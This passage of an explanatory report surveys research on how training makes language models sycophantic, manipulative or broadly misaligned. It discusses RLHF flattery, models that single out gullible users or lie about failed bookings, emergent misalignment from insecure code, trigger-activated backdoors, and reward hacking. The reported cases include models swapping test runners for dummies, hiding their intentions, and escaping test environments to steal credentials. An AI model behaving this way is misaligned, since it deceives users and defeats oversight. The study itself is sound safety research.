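A simple illustration with made-up numbers shows how a developer's choice of reward can turn this preference into a model's behaviour. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A correct reply scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the developer gives approval a weight of *w* and quality a weight of 1 − *w*, the total rewards are:

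- correct reply: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- flattering reply: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering reply scores higher once *w* exceeds one third. The developer can value quality more than approval and still reward flattery, because the two replies differ more on approval than on quality.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far training would then shift a model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In an idealised version of this training, the odds of one reply against another are multiplied by *e* raised to the power β*d*, where *d* is the first reply's lead in reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If the model in the illustration starts out flattering 20% of the time and β is 10, the results are:

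| Weight on approval | Reward for correct reply | Reward for flattering reply | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 10% |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 80% |

The same training procedure halves the flattery or quadruples it, depending on the weight. A real model can write many different flattering replies, and Shapira and colleagues prove that flattery increases exactly when the average of *e* raised to β times the reward is higher for flattering replies than for correct ones. This average counts high rewards more heavily, so a few flattering replies with very high rewards can raise the overall rate even if the typical one gets a low reward. If the model almost never flatters before training, moderate training changes little.

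Developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies, and any bias in those choices carries over to the model. If people choose a reply that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user 60% of the time, the standard method scores the agreeing reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger batch made agreement with the mistake more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Reward training can therefore make a model more honest on most questions but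 more sycophantic on a large minority.

Meta has tested chatbots trained for users' approval on real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the company's chatbot would get a heart emoji, which users add to about one message in 1,000. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for predicted hearts.

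Users gave the middle version 9.7% more hearts than the version that ignored them, and the last version 28% more. Both scored lower on safety, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts rose. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model learned to end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which is a mild case of reward hacking.

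The team also noticed that the reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Training on users' approval can therefore weaken safeguards against misuse even if no one is trying to remove them. They relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

Not every reward model favours the behaviour that users rate highly. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to get a model to take over a user's judgement. Choosing the answers that this reward model scored highest made such behaviour neither much more nor much less common, so a developer can evidently reduce the bias in users' raw ratings.

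### Models that single out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a model can learn to behave well with almost everyone while manipulating the few people who reward manipulation. This is harder to notice than a model flattering everyone.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to produce more of the kinds of replies that had earned good ratings. In one setting, users told an AI therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs or stealing. Some simulated users rewarded encouragement and others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them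 from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful urges, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

In another setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In separate training runs, the researchers used a second AI system to remove harmful conversations from the training data. A model trained this way learned to steer users away from booking rather than lie about it, and the researchers thought this would be harder to detect.

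Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to stop the manipulation, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change because they didn't include the kinds of users the model had learned to exploit. The result resembles the backdoor Souly and colleagues planted, except that no attacker chose the trigger.

The researchers simulated all the users and wrote some of them to reward harmful replies. The user descriptions also hinted at who was gullible, though the team reports that the effect did not depend on the exact hints. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find such users if they exist, but not how many there are or whether a large company's other reward signals would prevent the manipulation.

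### Reliance, and the return of ratings to training

The evidence that flattery makes people rely on a chatbot is weaker. The 13% rise that Cheng and colleagues measured was in what people said they would do after one conversation. Han and colleagues looked at actual behaviour and found that a 10-percentage-point increase in new users' rate of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people who enjoy a product both praise it and come back to it, so whatever prompted the hearts may not have caused users to return.

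OpenAI came closer to a direct test when it tried several versions of the April update on users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people given the sycophantic version were more likely to return daily. OpenAI hasn't published the figures, and the versions differed in other ways.

Users who return to ChatGPT more often aren't necessarily dependent on it in an unhealthy way. In research with OpenAI, MIT Media Lab reported a correlation between extended daily use of ChatGPT and worse outcomes for users, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

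OpenAI and Meta have both confirmed that they use users' ratings in training. Nobody has measured whether relying on a model changes how people rate it, so that users who have grown used to flattery push the next model further in the same direction. Williams and colleagues ran repeated rounds of rating and training, but only with simulated users. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations became more common among the Claude conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A feedback loop could produce that trend, but so could users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems, or a change in who leaves ratings.

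Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, though they haven't tested it, that ratings are more biased when people judge answers to their own questions. Someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it, while an independent rater may not share the mistake. If the conjecture is right, a company that replaces paid raters with users will get a more sycophantic model.

The April update also shows that public complaints can interrupt this loop. Users who had tried the model in tests liked it, but after release the most vocal users hated it, and OpenAI responded to their complaints within three days. The complaints gave OpenAI information that the ratings had not. They would help less against a model that manipulated only 2% of its users, because the other 98% would have no reason to complain.

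### Carelessness or ideology

There is good evidence that OpenAI was chasing growth, though this does not rule out a role for ideology. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success inside the company. In October, after users had complained that the less flattering GPT-5 was cold, the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

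Commercial pressure helps explain why OpenAI used ratings, which are free and plentiful, and why it released the update despite the testers' doubts. Critics who count the profit motive as an ideology would say that this proves their point. But a charity that trained a chatbot on the same ratings would face the same bias. Carelessness also explains only part of what happened. A more careful company would have tested for sycophancy and held the update back, but its training would still have produced a sycophantic model.

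The closest thing to an ideology here is the belief that whatever users like must be good for them. OpenAI acted on something like this belief when it based the release decision on the user tests. Yet its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, so the company had rejected the belief in writing and then trained a model partly as if it were true. By contrast, the warmth of the "friendly" personality that OpenAI later let customers choose is an instilled value, because the company offers it on purpose.

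### The four questions

Users wanted pleasant answers, and OpenAI wanted satisfied users. Neither wanted GPT-4o to cause harm. OpenAI meant to make the model supportive, but it later said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which the company had not meant to teach it.

GPT-4o's sycophancy would have happened with honest users, since honest users supplied the ratings. It also didn't require a political or philosophical doctrine, only a reward that gave too much weight to approval. The training explanation therefore fits this case better than any of the Grok incidents, except perhaps Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions. It is less clear that GPT-4o had acquired a goal, since it may only have learned a habit of agreeing.

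OpenAI could have prevented the release by testing for sycophancy or by giving its testers a veto, and it has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. To prevent the flattery itself, it would have had to change the reward. It could have given approval less weight or, as Shapira and colleagues propose, subtracted a penalty whenever the model agreed with a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. In the illustration, with equal weights on quality and approval, that penalty would be 0.1, which equals the flattering reply's lead.

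The developer would need a reliable way to detect when a model agrees with false beliefs, even if only by implication. Otherwise, training might teach the model to flatter in ways the detector misses. Similarly, in the booking experiment, the model trained on filtered data learned subtler manipulation than the one trained without a filter.

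## The insecure-code experiment

When OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' ratings, the model learned to do more of what users rated highly. Training can also produce bad behaviour that isn't in the training examples. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, and the model also told users that AI should enslave humans. They called this broad effect of narrow training "emergent misalignment".

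### The training and the test

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) used a training set of 6,000 requests for programming help, none of which mentioned security. Every answer consisted only of code with a vulnerability, without any comment. For instance, when a user asked for a function that copies a file, the code copied the file and then let anyone on the computer alter the copy.

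After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80% of its answers to similar requests, as the team expected. The team then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An unmodified GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for harm and for coherence, and the team discarded the incoherent ones. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. One answer advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman.

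The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50% in GPT-4.1. Because Betley and colleagues selected the questions, these figures don't estimate how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use. They also acknowledge that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

### The same code, requested for teaching

The researchers trained several other versions of the model to find out what caused the effect. A version trained on secure code stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning on code alone was not the cause. Another version was trained to comply with harmful requests (jailbreak fine-tuning). It complied, but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code model, by contrast, typically still refused openly harmful requests but gave vicious answers to innocent ones.

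The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for code with vulnerabilities, for example to teach a class about security. Models trained on this version showed no similar misalignment. A referee also wrote in *Nature*'s *Peer Review File* that the effect "doesn't appear" when users ask for insecure code.

The flawed code therefore can't explain the effect by itself. It implies different things about its author depending on whether the user asked for it. Someone who supplies flawed code on request is being helpful, while someone who gives it to an unsuspecting beginner is either careless or malicious. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent during training matters as well as the content of its answers.

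A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that an unknown programmer is malicious. If a malicious programmer plants a flaw 90% of the time and a well-meaning one makes the same mistake 10% of the time, each flawed answer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. After four such answers, the odds are 6,561 to 1,000 in favour of malice. But if the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of programmer would supply it equally often, so each answer would leave the odds unchanged.

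Training may have an effect similar to this calculation, although the model doesn't carry it out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning revises the model's internal estimate of what kind of author is producing the text. The comparison is rough, because the calculation would make malice nearly certain long before the 6,000th example, whereas the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers a fifth of the time.

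### The bad-character explanation

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a general version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many kinds of character in pretraining, because its training text contains many kinds, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this account, training on insecure code strengthens a bad character the model had already learned, so the model also shows that character's other habits.

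The main evidence comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, which showed that the effect wasn't specific to code. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

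The team also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, using a score that rewarded wrong answers. A score carries far less information than a complete example to imitate, so the team suspects that training drew on something already in the model. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of these models.

To look for such a character inside GPT-4o, the researchers studied its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad examples. They tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature to the activations while the model writes:

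new activations = old activations + *α* × direction of the feature

A positive *α* strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better.

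Steering is good evidence that the feature affects the behaviour, because the researchers changed the feature and watched the behaviour change. But it doesn't show that a single villainous persona is responsible for the misbehaviour. Several of the ten features concerned sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. The misbehaviour also varied with the training data, with models trained on code more often expressing a desire for control and those trained on bad advice more often giving harmful advice.

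Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening one feature in Google's Gemma 3 made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad examples. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

They then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated these features most. Many described fictional villains or people controlling and dominating others, while some were merely sarcastic. This fits the idea that models learn bad characters from text, although the documents came from a public collection that may differ from the models' training data.

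Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not reliably produce emergent misalignment. At higher learning rates the models mostly became incoherent. When Gemma 3 was trained on questions and answers that another language model had written from the same material, up to 10.4% of its answers were misaligned. With questions and answers based on random documents, the rate was 4.0% under the same settings. The subject matter therefore contributed, but so did either the format or the machine-written style. Wang and colleagues also had weak results with human-written data. Researchers have mostly demonstrated emergent misalignment with examples written by AI, so it is unclear how often ordinary human mistakes in a training set would cause it.

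### Rival explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment: How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2025) gives a simpler explanation, in which fine-tuning damages the model's earlier safety training and bad behaviour that was there all along comes back.

Erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears in models that never had any. Wang and colleagues found it in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Betley and colleagues found it in a model that had only been through pretraining, though they had to put their questions inside a programming task because the model answered everything with code. The exact rate in that model is hard to interpret, since a line of malicious code could reflect either the behaviour it was trained on or the broader misalignment.

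Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious challenge in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation, with bad behaviour spreading most to questions that resemble the training data. For each of 822 test questions, they measured the distance between the original model's activations and its average activations on the training questions. They defined distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity, so it is 0 when two sets of activations point in the same direction.

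Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to the nearer questions. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the ranking perfectly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations from before fine-tuning also predicted how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be.

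Li and colleagues then rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. These changes reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. The researchers also instructed unmodified models to act evil. If fine-tuning simply activates an evil character, these models should behave like emergently misaligned ones. The instructed models gave harmful answers, but a question's distance from the training data barely predicted, on average, whether they would answer it harmfully.

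These results count against the idea that a model turns evil in general. They fit better with a weaker version of the character account, in which a bad character takes over mainly in situations like the ones in training. Betley and colleagues had already found more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in the form of code. Distance from the training situations is better at predicting where the bad behaviour appears than at explaining why flawed code should lead to advice about hiring a hitman. Anthropic, where Marks and colleagues work, is confident that characters are an important part of how assistants behave but less sure that they explain it completely.

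### How robust the effect is

Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment many times, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how they measure it. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model did the judging and how they treated borderline scores. They also trained a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on toilet-related themes.

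A difference in scoring could not plausibly explain the gap between GPT-4o's rate of zero and a rate of 20%. But a study that reports a rate of 5% may have found only an effect that any strange training data would produce. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with similar overall rates can behave very differently, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour.

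Claims that the effect is easy to reverse also need caution. Wang and colleagues removed almost all the misalignment from their insecure-code model with just 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw something similar when they trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted further training on risky advice.

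But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the team could make the recovered model misaligned again. This shows that an effect of superficial features like length can look like a change in values. It doesn't refute OpenAI's result, which involved a different model and different data.

### Malicious fine-tuning

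Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, so a malicious customer can tamper with it. The best-known method is jailbreak fine-tuning, a form of misuse that trains the model to help its user do harm. In Betley and colleagues' comparison, it did not make the model hostile to everyone else.

Emergent misalignment makes possible a different kind of attack, in which someone trains a model to harm its honest users. Wang and colleagues warn that incorrect but innocent-looking examples may get past safeguards designed to catch malicious training data. A company that screens for violent or criminal material would find none in a set of bad car-maintenance tips. Betley and colleagues similarly say that most of the resulting harmful behaviours need not appear in the training data.

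An attacker can also hide the misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained models that became misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, so tests without the trigger would not reveal it. Their backdoor made the models broadly malicious, whereas the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining made a model write gibberish.

A customer's fine-tuned copy doesn't alter the version that everyone else uses, so the attacker would have to persuade people to use the copy or get bad examples into the developer's own data. A few bad examples might not be enough. In sets of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues saw misalignment when 25% of the health advice was bad, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the coding examples. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, a level at which the usual tests found no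 misbehaviour, so monitoring it might give a developer early warning.

### Text about AI misbehaving

If models learn characters from text, they might also learn how an AI is supposed to behave from stories and essays about dangerous AI. Some critics therefore suspect that developers who publish their fears about AI end up building those fears into their models.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of such text by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to filter out most discussion of AI and of unfriendly machines such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's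 documents and well in the other's.

The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The added documents covered only some of the scenarios, so the rest tested whether the documents' influence spread. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
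|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the models' choices, but the evidence that frightening text makes models worse is mixed. Adding frightening text raised the rate of misbehavior by six percentage points on the scenarios it covered and not at all on the others. A model that guessed would score 50%, so a score of 51% need not mean that the model preferred to misbehave.

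After all four models had the same fine-tuning, the one trained on extra examples of bad AI behaviour did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, though they did find lasting increases in misalignment with some other ways of adding the text. The benefit of good examples was much larger and survived fine-tuning. With a system prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

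The study tested small models on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how a more capable model would act. It also doesn't isolate the effect of developers' own writing, because the filter removed novels, news and technical papers, and developers wrote only a small part of that material. The results support adding examples of good behaviour more than they support developers keeping quiet about their fears.

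Anthropic came to a similar view about Claude 4, which had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats rather than tasks with tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

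Further training on documents about Claude's published principles and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This shows that such text can help, but it doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail. Tice and colleagues also found that adding good examples of AI behavior to pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### DeepSeek and politically sensitive subjects

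Researchers chose the training data in all these experiments, but political training may have had a similar effect on a released product, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The security company CrowdStrike reports in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese government.

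CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and added details to the system prompt, such as who the code was for, where they were based, or both. It tested 121 variations and ran each task five times. With no extra detail, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% was vulnerable, a relative increase of 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

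R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Before some refusals, R1 had planned the task in detail. CrowdStrike ran the model directly, without the filters in DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must come from the model's weights.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. The company suggests that training to comply with China's content rules taught the model to associate certain groups with something negative, which led it to "behave negatively" in an unrelated task. It calls this a possible case of emergent misalignment but says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

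The results may have simpler explanations than a malicious character. Each variation produced 250 answers, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so a few of the 121 variations would stand out by chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for several sensitive subjects standing out together. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to avoid these subjects, and a partly suppressed answer may be worse. R1 may also have learned from web text to associate some places or groups with poorer code.

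CrowdStrike also sells security products, so it benefits commercially from concern about insecure code. It relied on a language model to judge the code, although a person checked 85 of the answers and found the model 91% accurate. However, others can repeat the test, because the company published its method and the list of variations, and R1's weights are public. To find the cause, researchers would need to compare R1 with a copy that had not been given the political training.

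The study only modestly supports Musk's claim that political training can make a model dangerous. A rise from 19% to 27% is a serious problem for anyone who uses the code, but it falls far short of a model turning against people.

### The four questions

In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues meant only to teach GPT-4o to write insecure code, and they were surprised when it also behaved harmfully in other ways, such as praising Nazis. The harm didn't depend on dishonest users, since the test questions were innocent, or on anyone's ideology. The case therefore fits best with goals acquired in training, although the model hadn't acquired much of a goal. Betley and colleagues describe its behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any aim, so it is weak evidence for the kind of power-seeking that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss.

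Outside the laboratory, the narrow training that leads to misalignment could come from any of the sources people blame for it. A careless developer might include a large batch of wrong answers, a malicious customer might fine-tune a model on bad advice, or a government might require a doctrine that developers then train into their models. The evidence is strongest for the malicious customer, who can do exactly what the researchers did. It is weaker for the careless developer, because human-written data has rarely produced the effect, and weakest for the government doctrine, where it rests on CrowdStrike's guess about R1.

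In each case, someone can be to blame for the bad training examples without having intended how far their effects would spread. Even the malicious customer chooses only the examples, and the model's behaviour then depends on how it generalises from them. Removing the bad examples would prevent the harm, but changing the requests that come with them might also prevent it. The teaching control suggests that a developer who has to train on insecure code could make the training much safer by having the user in the examples ask for such code.

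## Experiments in which rewards taught the wrong goal

In the insecure-code experiment, GPT-4o had examples to imitate. Reinforcement learning instead gives a model only scores. Several experiments show that a model trained this way can learn a goal that no user asked for and no developer intended.

### Why a reward doesn't settle the goal

Let *R* be the reward a developer has in mind and *R*′ some other reward. Suppose the two agree for every situation *s* that comes up in training and every action *a* the model might take there:

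*R*(*s*, *a*) = *R*′(*s*, *a*)

The training program adjusts the weights using these numbers alone. If the developer had been rewarding *R*′ instead, the program would have made the same adjustments and produced the same model. So when two goals always earn the same score in training, the scores don't determine which one the model learns. The two goals may require different actions in a new situation, and the model's behaviour there depends on which one it happened to learn.

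*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity" and gives an example in which the developer makes no mistakes. An engineer trains a model on labels that are always correct. The model could learn to predict either the correct label or the label this engineer would give, and both strategies would work perfectly in training. They differ only on questions that the engineer would get wrong.

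The argument shows only that a model may learn the wrong goal. Something other than the reward must determine which goal it learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect training to favour whichever goal is easier to learn, perhaps because it depends on simpler features or is achieved more often along the way. They compare this to evolution, which selects for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

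### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation by experiment. Their best-known test uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In every training level the coin was at the far right, and a neural network learned to reach it reliably.

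When the researchers then moved the coin, the network still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. It had kept its skills but was using them for something other than what the researchers had rewarded, whereas in an ordinary failure the network dies or gets stuck. Further tests suggested that it had learned to move right rather than to look for the wall at the end. The coin still had some effect on its behavior, since the network missed it less often than a player who couldn't see it would have.

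In a second game, the network learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers offered it a red line and a yellow gem instead, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

A third game shows that the two goals needn't match perfectly in training. The network earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the network routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

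Language models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the training questions were multiple-choice and the correct answer was always A. The reward was accurate for every question, but the model learned to choose answers by their position.

### Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking

In CoinRun, the network learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. This differs from reward hacking, where the reward itself is wrong, as when weak tests reward faulty code. A developer can stop that hack by fixing the tests, but the CoinRun reward had no error to fix.

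The two problems can also occur together, if a model that earns rewards by cheating learns something that affects its behaviour elsewhere. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in a study published in November 2025. They used reinforcement learning to train a pretrained model on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used in developing Claude. These tasks had loopholes, such as one that let a program quit and report success before any test had run.

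The researchers told the model about the loopholes, in one version of the experiment through the system prompt and in another by first training it on documents that described them. The model learned to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it also began to consider harmful goals and to cooperate with imaginary criminals, neither of which the researchers had trained it to do. Some of its behaviour worked against human oversight. For example, it hid its intentions 70% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*. Like Betley and colleagues' figures, this one doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use.

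Training on human feedback only partly solved the problem. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but was still misaligned in programming tasks, so a developer who tested it only by chatting would have missed the misalignment.

Changing the wording of the system prompt used in training worked much better. When researchers told the model in the prompt that cheating was allowed, it still cheated but showed far less of the other bad behaviour. When they strictly forbade cheating, the other bad behaviour increased. Researchers call the permissive version inoculation prompting.

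The likely explanation resembles the one for Betley and colleagues' teaching control, in which training on insecure code did no wider damage if the user had asked for such code. A model that cheats after being told not to earns its reward by disobeying. Training then strengthens whatever in the model produces disobedience, and some of that carries over to other tasks. If the prompt permits cheating, the same program earns the same reward, but the model is no longer disobeying. The prompt doesn't stop the cheating, and the model may even learn to cheat faster. Anthropic says it uses this method when training Claude, as a backstop in case some cheating goes undetected.

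### Attempts to repeat the result

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training tasks or Claude's weights, so several teams have tried the experiment on open models. Their results disagree.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) provides the clearest confirmation. Jose and Stastny gave a Llama model with 70 billion weights 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model learned to cheat almost every time. Its misalignment rose as it began to cheat, but did not rise in models that never learned to cheat. In one misalignment evaluation, the model worked as an assistant at a trading firm and could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. Models trained with a prompt that permitted cheating scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never cheated.

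Before the reinforcement learning, they also tried giving the model permission to reward hack by training it on about 56,000 machine-written documents which claimed that reward hacking helps developers find and repair weaknesses. The training seemed to instill this view. The model's outputs praised reward hacking, maintained that position in debate and approved of the model's own cheating.

But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models that had never read the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on an average of ten measures, while the other models' five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the chance that all four of its runs would score higher than the other five would be one in 126. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between reward hacking and misbehaviour.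 The views a model professed about cheating did not predict what it would learn from cheating.

In experiments by a team at the UK AI Security Institute, open models learned to cheat consistently but became broadly misaligned only some of the time. The team found no measurable benefit from permitting the cheating.

In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) found almost no broad misalignment. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied programming tasks without telling them about the loopholes, and both learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models cheated more in unfamiliar tasks, mostly ones that resembled their training. But on the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, their scores stayed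 near zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training.

Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to make the models worse by telling them during training that cheating was a sign of "a broken, misaligned model". The models cheated less for a while, then went back to cheating, but still showed no wider misbehaviour.

These models weren't immune to broad misalignment, because both developed it when the team fine-tuned them on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that varied tasks taught separate tricks rather than a general disposition. They also think that telling a model about reward hacking beforehand may present hacking as a single trait that the model already associates with a malicious character. They acknowledge that their training may simply have been too weak.

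A commenter on their post wrote that several earlier attempts to produce broad misalignment this way had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published studies make the effect look more reliable than it is. The evidence shows that rewarding a model for cheating can lead it to cause unrelated harm, but nobody can yet predict when it will.

### Models that pursue the score itself

Anthropic's later work found a narrower effect that looks more like a goal. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew were hackable. They wanted to approximate a training run at a company that had put little effort into preventing reward hacking.

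In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, much as OpenAI's agents had done outside the laboratory. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in these exercises. The trained model also gave advice on making bioweapons when a grader rewarded it, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score. When a test had no obvious grader, or offered no reward for misbehaving, the trained model appeared aligned.

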